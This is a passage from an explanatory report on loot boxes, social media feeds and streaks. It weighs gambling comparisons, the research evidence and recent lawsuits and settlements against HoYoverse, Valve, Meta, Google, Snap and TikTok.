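Much of the case was about how HoYoverse described the odds. An advertisement that appeared more than a million times promised a "huge drop-rate boost" for a featured hero. According to the FTC, the chance had risen only in that players could not get the hero at all at other times. The agency put the real chance at 0.3% per draw, or less than 15% over 50 draws.

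The FTC's figure leaves out the guarantee, while HoYoverse's 1.6% includes it but covers all five-star heroes. Over many draws, a player would get the featured hero about 1.1% of the time. Players can't see from any of these percentages what the hero is likely to cost. A notice stating that the hero takes 94 draws on average and 180 at most, with the price in dollars, would be more useful. Rules that only require companies to disclose odds might not produce such a notice, since the menus in *Genshin Impact* already listed several odds.

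The complaint also describes an influencer's video that HoYoverse paid for. She appeared to win a featured hero after opening twelve boxes in a row, and said she had expected to be there all night. The FTC concluded that someone had edited the video to show a fake win, because the game allows at most ten boxes at a time and the star before her prize was purple when it should have been gold. The video received more than ten million views. HoYoverse had final approval of it, so if the account is accurate, the company at least failed to stop an advertisement that made winning look much easier than it was.

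The proposed order, as the FTC summarised it, required a parent's consent before anyone under 16 could buy a loot box. It also required HoYoverse to disclose odds and exchange rates, and to let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. The last requirement removes some of the confusion over currencies, but players still have to buy a random draw rather than the hero they want.

All five commissioners voted to refer the case, but two supported only the counts on children's privacy and misleading odds. The agency also gave other businesses fairly mild advice, saying that mystery prizes "can be a fun surprise" if companies are truthful about the odds and the cost.

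### Whether loot boxes are gambling

In February 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve, the American company behind *Counter-Strike 2*, accusing it of promoting illegal gambling through loot boxes. She wants Valve to stop, compensate users and pay a fine of three times its profits from the boxes, according to the Associated Press article *New York sues Counter-Strike game developer saying ‘loot boxes’ promote gambling* (2026).

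Players of *Counter-Strike* pay $2.49 for a key to open a box. Mondaq's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes As Illegal Gambling* reports that one box has about a 0.26% chance of containing the rarest item. At those odds, a player needs about 385 keys on average to get it, which is $958. Most boxes contain an item that resells for pennies, far less than the price of the key. The game shows a spinning wheel that slows to a stop on the prize, and New York's attorney general compares it to a slot machine.

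Valve replied in a statement quoted in Gamereactor's *Valve claps back against New York attorney general lawsuit*. It compared its boxes to packs of baseball or Pokémon cards, which generations of children have bought, opened and traded. It also said that most of its players never open a box, and that those who don't are at no disadvantage because the items are purely cosmetic.

The comparison with trading cards is reasonable, but one reason for the law to treat digital packs more strictly is speed. A child who wants another pack of cards has to go back to the shop, while a player can buy the next key in seconds. The argument that most players never open a box is weaker because, as with gambling, a minority can still suffer serious harm. Not every company can say that its items are cosmetic. According to the FTC, HoYoverse described *Genshin Impact* as "pay to win" in a marketing presentation.

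The main dispute in court is whether the prizes are things of value. Gamers have brought a separate class action in Washington state, and Mondaq's *Loot Box Litigation Intensifies As Valve Fights Gambling Claims* describes the arguments. Valve says that players cannot redeem the items directly for cash. The gamers reply that Valve runs the market where people trade them, shows prices in dollars, takes a fee on each sale and lets sellers spend the proceeds on games and hardware. New York's attorney general also says that Valve has helped outside marketplaces where players sell items for cash. One skin reportedly sold for more than $1 million.

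Earlier cases against games without such a visible market have failed. In 2023, a federal court in California dismissed *Mai v. Supercell*, a claim over two mobile games, partly because the players had received what they paid for, a box with random contents. Valve defeated the last of an earlier series of gambling lawsuits in 2022, according to PC Gamer's *New York sues Valve for 'letting children and adults illegally gamble'* (2026). In July 2026, the gamers suing Valve in Washington were still asking the judge not to dismiss their case, according to Adlin's (2026) *Gamers Fight To Keep Valve 'Loot Box' Gambling Claims Alive*.

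A test based on resale value fits the traditional idea of gambling, but it is an awkward way to protect players. A company could avoid meeting the test by stopping players from selling their items, while keeping the same odds, animations and prices. Players could then not recover any of their money. Consumer law doesn't have this problem because a company can mislead people about the odds whether or not the prize can be resold.

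The attorney general also argues that children introduced to gambling are four times as likely to develop a gambling problem later. This statistic has the same weakness as the loot box surveys, because children who gamble early may differ from others in ways that also put them at risk. A simpler reason to treat children separately is that they are less able to work out what a draw costs.

Some governments have restricted loot boxes directly. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes could break the country's existing gambling law, and Brazil passed a law in 2025 that bans them in games aimed at children and teenagers or likely to attract them. Rules for minors are easier to justify than a general ban, but rules that depend on a player's age work only as well as the age checks. According to the American complaints, Valve does not verify its users' ages, and *Genshin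 Impact* let players of any age spend hundreds of dollars within moments.

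## Feeds and notifications on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok

Instagram, YouTube and TikTok are free to use and make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Critics often compare the apps to slot machines. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms. The evidence that people use these apps more than they would like is fairly good, but the evidence that particular features cause addiction or mental illness is weaker.

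### The slot machine comparison

Refreshing a feed looks a lot like playing a slot machine. The user pulls down on the screen, waits a moment and sees something new, which may or may not be interesting.

The reward schedule can differ from a slot machine's, though. Suppose messages and likes arrive at random, two an hour on average. Someone who checks every 30 minutes finds something on about 63% of checks, while someone who checks every five minutes finds something on only about 15% and receives no more messages or likes in total. On a slot machine, twice as many spins bring twice as many wins on average. Checking for messages is therefore closer to a variable-interval schedule. That does not make it harmless, because Ferster and Skinner's pigeons, trained on such a schedule, kept pecking long after the food stopped.

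Scrolling fits the comparison with gambling machines better, because more swipes bring more good posts. With infinite scroll, the app loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed never ends.

| Feature | Nearest equivalent in gambling | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing | Pressing the spin button | Messages and likes arrive with time, however often the user checks |
| Infinite scroll | Credits, which remove the pause between bets | Each post costs time, not money |
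| Autoplay | Automatic play on online slots | The viewer can enjoy each video for its own sake |
| Like counts | Payouts | Other people decide whether to give them |
| Notifications | A casino's marketing messages | Many contain news from people the user knows |

Infinite scroll and autoplay make continuing easier than stopping, much as bill acceptors and comfortable chairs do in a casino. They are not rewards, so an experiment on reward schedules can't show how well these features work.

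The biggest difference between gambling and scrolling through a feed is that scrolling requires no bet. Gamblers who are losing have a reason to continue, which is to win their money back. People who have spent an hour on dull videos have no such reason, because they can't recover the time. But gamblers have to stop when they run out of money, and scrolling has no equivalent limit.

A feed also lacks the fixed odds of a slot machine. A spin is equally likely to win whoever is playing, while an app chooses the next video partly from what the user has watched before. A feed can also contain things of real value, such as a message from a friend or instructions for fixing a tap, so a person who keeps looking may simply be finding things they like.

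### Likes and the timing of posts

Likes are the part of social media that researchers can most easily treat as a reward, because they are countable and follow a definite action. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people time their posts as a model of reward learning predicts. In the model, posting often takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. A simple version of the trade-off is:

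cost per post = *C* ÷ *t* + *R* × *t*

Here *t* is the gap between posts, *C* is how much the person minds the effort of posting, and *R* is the average rate of likes. The best gap is the square root of *C* ÷ *R*. If *C* is 40, the best gap is two days for someone who gets 10 likes a day and one day for someone who gets 40. People in the model don't have to calculate this, because they adjust the gap after each post, depending on whether the post did better or worse than they had come to expect.

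The researchers compared this model with one in which each person posts at a steady average rate and ignores likes. They used records from 2,039 Instagram users, who had posted an average of 418 times each, and 2,127 users of forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The learning model did better for about 70% of the Instagram users. In all four datasets, past likes helped predict when the next post would come.

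Someone on holiday might post more often and also get more likes because their pictures are better, so records like these cannot establish that the likes caused the posting. The researchers therefore varied the rate of likes in an online experiment with 176 people and confirmed that it affected how quickly they posted.

This is good evidence that likes act as rewards, but not that social media works like a slot machine, because the study tested how many likes people got rather than how unpredictable the likes were. The model makes the same prediction whether rewards depend on the number of responses or on the passage of time. It also describes posting, while much of the time people worry about is spent watching and scrolling. Adjusting to feedback isn't the same as compulsion, since people who tell more stories because their friends laugh are learning from reward in the same way.

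According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, Meta tested hiding like counts in January 2020, in an experiment called Project Daisy, after research associated getting fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. State attorneys general later alleged, citing evidence, that Meta had estimated that hiding the counts would reduce its advertising revenue by 1% and then declined to make the setting the default. If they are right, Meta kept the counts partly for the money, but that would not show that it introduced them to make teenagers use the app compulsively.

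### Notifications and stopping points

Unlike a slot machine, a phone can alert people in another room and draw them back to an app. Notifications also give people a reason to check between alerts, in case something has arrived.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) had some people receive their notifications in a few scheduled batches a day, while others received them as usual or not at all. The batched group reported better moods and felt more attentive and more in control of their phones. Those who received no notifications gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. So the alerts had some value to people, and their timing caused at least part of the trouble. These outcomes were self-reported, and people who knew the experiment had changed their notifications may have expected to feel better.

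Evidence on scrolling is thinner. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Baughan and colleagues built an app for reading Twitter and added features such as custom lists, time limits and labels marking what a person had already seen. These features made people less likely to scroll without awareness of what they were doing. Some users said losing themselves in the feed had been a pleasant break, while others could not remember what they had read and felt they had wasted their time. Gamblers gave similarly mixed accounts of the machine zone. Because the app changed several things, the study does not isolate the effect of infinite scroll.

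### Using an app more than one would like

People often say they spend too long on their phones, but they may say so only because it is expected. Economists have looked for stronger evidence by observing what people do when given a way to cut down.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment with American smartphone users. They paid some of them to temporarily use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that past use increases present use. They also gave some people a tool for limiting their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. People who can easily control their use have little reason to set such limits. The economists concluded that self-control problems account for a substantial minority of social media use.

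This is better evidence of what people want on reflection than a complaint is, because people acted on it. It also suggests that self-control problems don't explain most use. The exact share depends on the economists' model, and some participants may have set limits because the researchers had just given them a new tool.

Bursztyn and colleagues found another reason people use products they would rather be without. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), they asked American college students what it would take to leave TikTok or Instagram for a while. On average, students wanted to be paid to leave on their own, but would have paid for themselves and other students to leave together.

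The two answers are consistent. Suppose that, compared with a world without the app, a student loses £5 of enjoyment a month when everyone uses it and £20 when everyone else uses it but the student doesn't. The student should demand £15 to leave alone and be willing to pay £5 for everyone to leave. Someone who looked only at the first answer would wrongly conclude that the app makes the student better off.

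A student in this position is making a sensible choice, given what everyone else is doing. This explanation requires neither poor self-control nor unpredictable rewards. A better screen-time tool would not help much, but a limit that applied to all the student's friends might. Slot machines seldom create this problem, since fear of being left out is rarely why people play them.

### Habit and addiction

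A habit is something a person does almost automatically in a familiar situation, such as opening Instagram on the bus. An addiction usually also involves craving, distress, harm and failed attempts to stop. Social media use can become habitual without any of these.

Anderson and Wood (2025) argue in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* that many people confuse habit with addiction. Their first study recruited 380 American adults who used Instagram, as Nautilus reports, and their research covered more than 1,000 people in all. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), they concluded that excessive use is usually a habit and that frequent users overestimate how addicted they are.

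Anderson and Wood found that people who thought of their use as an addiction felt less able to control it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2025), they advise policymakers and journalists to use the word more selectively. Someone with a habit can move the app off the home screen or leave the phone in another room, but may not try if they believe they have a disease.

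Their argument is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they are addicted. But they studied adults on one app, whereas most of the lawsuits are about children. People can also regret a habit, and a company can encourage it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's results do not depend on calling anyone an addict.

According to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* (2023), neither of the two main diagnostic manuals defined social media addiction as a disorder. Researchers use several overlapping labels, including "excessive," "pathological" and "problematic" use, so studies that report different rates may be measuring different things.

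The link with mental health is similarly disputed. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed large surveys and found that teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower wellbeing. They considered the effect too small to justify a change in policy, and part of it may exist because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones. The weak link is a good argument against blaming social media for most teenage unhappiness, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to some teenagers. A small average can hide such harm, and screen time counts an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of videos about dieting.

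### The K.G.M. verdict

The first case to reach a jury was about one such person, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

According to WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the plaintiff's lawyers argued that the companies had used endless feeds, autoplay and notifications to "hook" young users. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos, because Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post.

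Meta argued that her mental health problems had other causes, such as a turbulent home life, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media. Its data showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average. That is strong evidence against claims about Shorts, but she had begun watching YouTube's ordinary videos long before Shorts launched in 2020.

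She had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that the apps were the only or main cause. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent, had known or should have known of the danger to minors, and had failed to warn of it adequately. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

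The jury awarded 3 million dollars in compensation and another 3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70% of the total, or 4.2 million dollars, and YouTube for 30%. Both companies said they would appeal. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes a Meta statement that called teenage mental health "profoundly complex". The trial court has since refused to overturn the verdict.

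KIOS also reported that the jury had found the apps deliberately addictive, but the findings that WPXI lists are narrower. The jury found negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. It also found "malice, oppression or fraud," but malice in California law includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, which a company can do without intending to addict anyone.

The verdict proves very little scientifically. A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely than not to be true of one person. The jury could not compare K.G.M. with the same child raised in the same home without Instagram, and it could not determine how many other children the apps have harmed. It also had to separate the effects of the apps' design from those of their content, which is harder to do in practice than in law. An endless feed of gardening tips has the same design as an endless feed of dieting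 videos, but a child might be much better off with the gardening tips. The jury did hear witnesses and see evidence that most researchers never get, so the documents made public in the trial may turn out to be more useful than its conclusion about cause.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of designing features that drive compulsive use by children. On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The judge approved the agreement by the next day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement sets no legal precedent (Fortune, 2026).

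Meta lists the terms in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). They apply to users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook in the participating states and territories, and most last ten years.

| Feature | What changes for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour limit across both apps, which only a parent can lift |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
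| Notifications | Muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, apart from direct messages and security alerts |
| Long sessions | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Like counts | Hidden |
| Personalised feed | On, but the teenager can switch to an unpersonalised one and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay | On, but the teenager can turn it off and a parent can require it |

Direct messages remain available during the time limit and at night, so the settlement restricts feeds and short videos more than conversations with friends. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce use that people regret.

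The unpersonalised feed is an option, although some reports described it as a default. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) calls it an option, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that teenagers and parents get "an option to set their default feed" to posts from accounts they follow, newest first. That phrase probably caused the confusion. Reports also differ on whether the settlement covers infinite scroll. Fortune lists it among the features that the settlement curbs, while an expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says the settlement does not address it. Meta's own list includes prompts that interrupt long sessions but nothing that would make the feed end.

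The defaults probably matter a great deal, because someone who has trouble stopping must decide to turn off autoplay, while the two-hour limit applies automatically. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, criticises the settlement for leaving feeds that maximise attention switched on, with a reminder four times a year that another kind exists. It adds that Europeans have had such an alternative for years without measurable evidence that it makes young people happier. That could mean that personalisation does little harm, or that hardly anyone switches.

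Reports also differ on the total payment. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, New Jersey's attorney general announced up to 17.1 billion dollars, of which 12.1 billion is guaranteed. Meta gives a total of about 18 billion, with 12.7 billion guaranteed. Meta's figure appears to include a separate agreement with Texas, since the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reaches about 18 billion by adding that agreement to the multistate settlement. Meta will pay over ten years.

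Meta owes the remaining 5 billion or so only if its competitors accept similar limits and make their own payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit also falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta says that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app just move to another. The concern is reasonable, and Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest that teenagers would mind a limit less if their friends had one too. The argument is also convenient for Meta, which would otherwise lose users to its rivals. Keller, a specialist in internet law, knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors (*A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, 2026).

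An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, which could help show whether time limits and prompts work. But a researcher quoted by Bansal and Hendrix says the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and outside scientists may learn little from the largest change to teenagers' feeds that anyone has tried.

### The Snap trial and other American cases

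A second Los Angeles trial, due in the autumn, was to cover the claims of two more teenagers. S.J., 16, and K.D.B., 18, said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and other platforms at around 9. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta reached its last settlement two days after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only remaining defendant.

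Snap then also settled with both teenagers, their lawyers announced on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The jury had not yet been chosen, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, so there was no verdict. A settlement is weak evidence for or against the company, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it expects to win. Thousands of similar cases are still pending.

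New Mexico did not join Meta's settlement because it had already won in court. In March a jury set a penalty of 375 million dollars, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another 567 million to address harm to young people. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s. That averages about three hours a day, compared with two in the settlement, although someone who uses three hours every day has no time left for longer weekend sessions. Meta disputes the verdict. A separate 25-billion-dollar penalty in New Mexico in October concerned privacy and hate speech, not compulsive use.

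TikTok settled with Alabama in September, on terms that Keller describes as similar to Meta's and identical in places. It pays $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Neither TikTok nor YouTube had joined Meta's agreement by early November.

California has gone further than any of these settlements. A law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September bans autoplay and "addictive feeds" for under-16s from 1 January 2027. It defines an addictive feed as one that uses information about the user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise other users' posts. This definition covers most personalised feeds, whether or not a child uses them compulsively.

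Google, Meta and TikTok each sued on 4 November to block the law. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, they argue that choosing how to display posts is protected speech and that the law overrides parents' choices. Google adds that recommendations help young viewers find suitable videos and that YouTube already turns autoplay off by default for under-18s. No court had ruled on the challenges by 6 November.

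### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the act, has to show that TikTok failed to take a foreseeable risk seriously enough. It does not need to show that TikTok harmed a particular child, which would be much harder to establish from the company's own documents.

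In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. It said that constantly "rewarding" users with new content puts them on "autopilot." IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) lists evidence the Commission thought TikTok had ignored, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. These measures are only rough signs of compulsion, since someone may open an app 50 times a day to answer friends.

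The Commission also found that people could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommendations. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless," as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

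A second set of preliminary findings, issued on 6 November, concerned what TikTok recommends rather than how it keeps people scrolling. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes," in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Jurors in the K.G.M. case had to ignore this kind of content.

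One suggested remedy is for TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to rely more on what users say they want. The Commission found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). A person can watch a distressing video to the end and still not want another, so viewing time can be a poor guide to what people want on reflection. Stated preferences can be unreliable too, because people may ask for documentaries and then find that they prefer cat videos.

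TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*). Both sets of findings are still preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's files, reply and propose changes before a final decision. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission told Meta in July to change similar features on Facebook and Instagram.

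## Streaks and daily rewards

A streak counts the consecutive days on which someone has done something, such as finishing a language lesson or sending a friend a photo. Unlike the rewards from slot machines and feeds, a streak's reward is predictable, because a lesson today adds one to the count. People feel pressure to come back because missing a day resets the count to zero.

Daily login rewards in mobile games work like streaks, except that a player who misses a day loses items rather than a streak count. Neither needs randomness, so research on variable-ratio schedules can't explain their appeal.

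### The growing cost of a missed day

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone may be showing it if they turn down a coin toss that would either win them £150 or lose them £100, since the toss is worth £25 on average.

The language-learning company Duolingo attributes the pull of its streaks to loss aversion. According to its blog, beginners enjoy watching the number grow, since going from 2 days to 3 is a 50% increase. Going from 200 to 201 is only a 0.5% increase, and by then people practise mainly to avoid losing the streak. The company acknowledges that losing a streak does not reduce how much Spanish a learner knows.

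A long streak would be hard to abandon even without loss aversion. Suppose a learner values each day of a streak at 1 penny and dislikes doing a lesson as much as losing £1. On day 20, skipping the lesson would lose only 20 pence of value, so the learner skips it. After about day 100, losing the streak would be worse than doing the lesson. If losses feel twice as bad as equal gains feel good, the learner reaches this point at about day 50. Loss aversion therefore makes people protect a streak sooner, but people who protect long streaks are not necessarily loss averse.

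After a break, the same learner has no streak to protect and earns only a penny for starting again, so the streak stops motivating people once they lapse.

### Duolingo's reminders and freezes

Duolingo's users extend their streaks by completing one lesson a day. Lenny's Newsletter, which interviewed Jackson Shuttleworth, the head of Duolingo's retention team, reports that the company originally tied streaks to points and that this confused people. Duolingo has run more than 600 experiments on the feature.

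In *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, Jorge Mazal, Duolingo's former chief product officer, says the first big success was a late-night notification that warned people they were about to lose their streak. He writes that a growing streak makes people care a little more each day about coming back, which he calls "the exact behavior we want in our users."

A Streak Freeze protects the count when someone misses a day. Learners buy freezes with in-app currency and can hold two at a time. Some apps also let users repair a broken streak by doing extra activity, watching an advert or paying.

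Even very reliable people usually need streak freezes to keep a long streak. Someone with a 98% chance of practising on any given day has only a 13% chance of doing so for 100 days in a row. If the app allows two missed days, the chance of keeping the streak rises to 68%. A freeze gives the learner a day off and preserves the streak, so they still have a reason to return.

Lenny Distilled, an unofficial digest of Shuttleworth's interview, quotes him as saying that people on long streaks should get less flexibility. This makes sense if the aim is daily use, because a long streak already gives them a strong reason to return. But they would also be the most upset by losing their streak.

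Duolingo has published some results of its own tests. *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) reports two more of the company's results, and the newsletter Normcore Tech summarises a Duolingo paper on choosing reminders.

| Change to Duolingo | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| New animation when a streak grows | New learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app seven days later |
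| Letting learners hold two freezes | 0.38% more daily active learners |
| Highlighting streaks | 1% more daily active users, and 3% higher retention after 14 days |
| Offering a "streak wager," a bet of in-app currency on keeping a streak | 14% higher retention after seven days |
| Using past responses to choose which reminder to send | 0.5% more daily active users, and over 2% higher retention of new users |

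All these figures are self-reported. The blog post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the first two, and Aulagnon and colleagues note that the tests they cite are not described in detail. Most of the effects are small, but even a small percentage of Duolingo's users is a lot of people. More importantly, every outcome in the table measures use, so none shows that anyone learned more.

Duolingo also says that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times as likely to finish their course. That comparison is weak evidence that streaks help, because keen learners are more likely both to practise for a week and to finish. Mazal acknowledges the same problem with a similar finding, that people who reached ten days were much less likely to leave.

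### Experiments on intact and broken streaks

Researchers can separate the effect of a streak from a person's keenness by giving people identical experiences and varying only what the log shows. Silverman and Barasch (2022) did this in seven studies in *On or Off Track*. They put the total number of participants at more than 4,000 in their INSEAD Knowledge summary, *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*.

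In one experiment, all participants completed four strength exercises. An app then showed some of them that it had logged all four, and showed others that it had failed to log the last one. When they chose their next exercise, 66% of those with an intact streak picked another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Both groups knew they had done the same four exercises, so the difference came from the app's record alone.

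Another experiment compared logged streaks with no log. Participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian in what they believed was an app under development. Those with an intact Portuguese streak were more likely to continue with Portuguese when the app highlighted the streak, while those with a broken streak were less likely to continue when it highlighted the break. So a streak counter can reduce use as well as increase it, and its overall effect depends on how many people break their streaks and what the app shows them afterwards.

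Silverman and Barasch argue that keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning a language. Two of their other results fit this explanation. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves than when they blamed something like a fault in the app, and it discouraged them less when they could repair the streak. Silverman said on a Charles Schwab podcast that repairing the streak restored only part of the lost motivation.

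Almost half the participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advert, to keep or repair a streak. People with intact streaks also felt a greater sense of accomplishment than people with broken streaks or no log, so participants may have enjoyed the streak even though they disliked the advert. Their willingness to watch it may therefore not be a case of wanting without liking.

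These experiments are good evidence that a logged streak affects the next choice. They are weaker evidence about 1,000-day streaks, because most of the streaks in them consisted of a few actions in a single session. People who have spent years on a streak may react much more strongly to losing it.

### Streak messages to pupils in Peru

Aulagnon and colleagues tested streaks over a longer period and also measured learning. They randomly assigned 60,000 pupils aged roughly 9 to 12 to receive different messages about a free maths app, which offered 30 exercises a week during the summer holiday of 2022. One group received messages about their streaks of completed weeks, a second received personalised reminders and praise, and a third received a generic reminder. A control group received nothing during the six-week trial.

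| Messages | Pupils who used the app at least once | Share of weeks in which those pupils used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| Generic reminder | 6.7% | 34.2% |
| Personalised reminder | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Streak | 8.1% | 41.1% |

Personalised reminders led more pupils to start, while pupils who received streak messages came back more often once they had started. These effects roughly cancelled out, so total use was about the same in both groups. The last column also compares slightly different kinds of pupils. If personalised reminders brought in more children who were only mildly interested, that group's average would be lower even if streak messages were no better at bringing pupils back.

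Only 1,503 pupils took the final maths test. Among them, the streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group, but its scores did not differ significantly from those of the two reminder groups. A company that wants people to practise may therefore get much of the benefit from a good reminder, without using a streak that people can lose.

The researchers found no sign that broken streaks discouraged the pupils, who did not stay away longer than those who received personalised reminders. This may be because the messages encouraged pupils with no streak to start a new one, whereas Silverman and Barasch drew people's attention to the break. The Peruvian streaks also counted weeks, so one busy day could not end them.

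Aulagnon and colleagues report that the charity Khan Academy withdrew streaks from its learning platform because losing one for reasons outside a learner's control could be demotivating. Khan Academy has since brought them back, and its *Keeping your streak alive* says that half a million learners kept a streak going in a single week. That figure shows that streaks are popular, but not whether losing one still demotivates learners.

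### After the streak ends

In May 2016 GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, removed streak counters from its users' profiles without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs studied the activity of 433,138 users before and after the change in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (2020). Of the streaks that began in early 2016 and lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began a year later.

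The counters also seem to have led users to make some token contributions. During streaks of 60 days or more, users made only one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. Among people who had achieved a 20-day streak, the share of work done at weekends fell slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0%. The study is only moderate evidence that the counters encouraged people to work for the sake of the number, because a single contribution can be valuable and other things may have changed at GitHub over the year.

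Some users had joined a public challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Some of them gave up soon after the streak counters disappeared, which suggests that the counters had been helping them. Others carried on to 100 days and then stopped almost immediately, so they could pursue their own goal without a counter.

In *The dark side of streaking*, Ingalls, Larade and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 recreational runners who had run every day for at least 100 days and then stopped. Before their streaks ended, several ran while injured, one in "pure agony". Another waited until midnight the night before an operation to fit in one last run. Afterwards, the runners felt sadness, anger or relief, sometimes all at once, and some described a period of grief. The three who had ended their streaks by choice, without an injury, did not report grief.

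All the runners who were physically able eventually went back to running regularly, and none regretted the streak. However, the researchers recruited them through a Facebook group for streak runners, and people who had given up running in disgust would probably have left the group. The interviews show that streaks can lead people to hurt themselves, but not how often this happens.

### Snapchat streaks and login calendars

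On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak alive by sending each other photos or videos every day. If either forgets, both lose it. If each friend has a 98% chance of remembering on any given day, independently of the other, the streak has less than a 2% chance of reaching 100 days, compared with 13% if it depended on only one person. In practice, friends remind each other, which makes the streak last longer and gives both of them another reason to open the app.

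A teenager who is tired of a streak may continue because stopping would look like a comment on the friendship. If the friend feels the same way, both may want to stop but neither wants to stop first, much like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok or Instagram together. But a streak may also help two shy 13-year-olds stay in touch.

van Essen and Van Ouytsel (2023), in *Snapchat streaks*, surveyed 2,483 Belgian adolescents with an average age of 13. Those who kept streaks reported more problematic smartphone use. Adolescents with longer streaks, or streaks with more people, also tended to report more problematic use and more fear of missing out, but these relationships were weak. Any teenager who uses a phone heavily has more opportunities to keep streaks, so the survey is poor evidence for the claims in lawsuits against Snapchat's owner that the app's design harmed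 particular children.

A login calendar in a mobile game offers a prize for each day the player opens the game. The rule for missed days matters more than the prizes. Suppose a calendar gives 10 coins on each of the first six days and 100 on the seventh, then starts again. A player who logs in every day gets 160 coins a week. If a missed day pauses the calendar, a player who skips every seventh day averages 137 coins a week. If a missed day resets it, the same player gets 60 coins a week.

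When a reward calendar shows its items in advance, players are not disappointed by what they receive and can decide whether the items are worth the trouble. But the items may be useful only to someone who keeps playing, and players may only have to open the game to collect them. Logins could then stay high after people have stopped enjoying the game.

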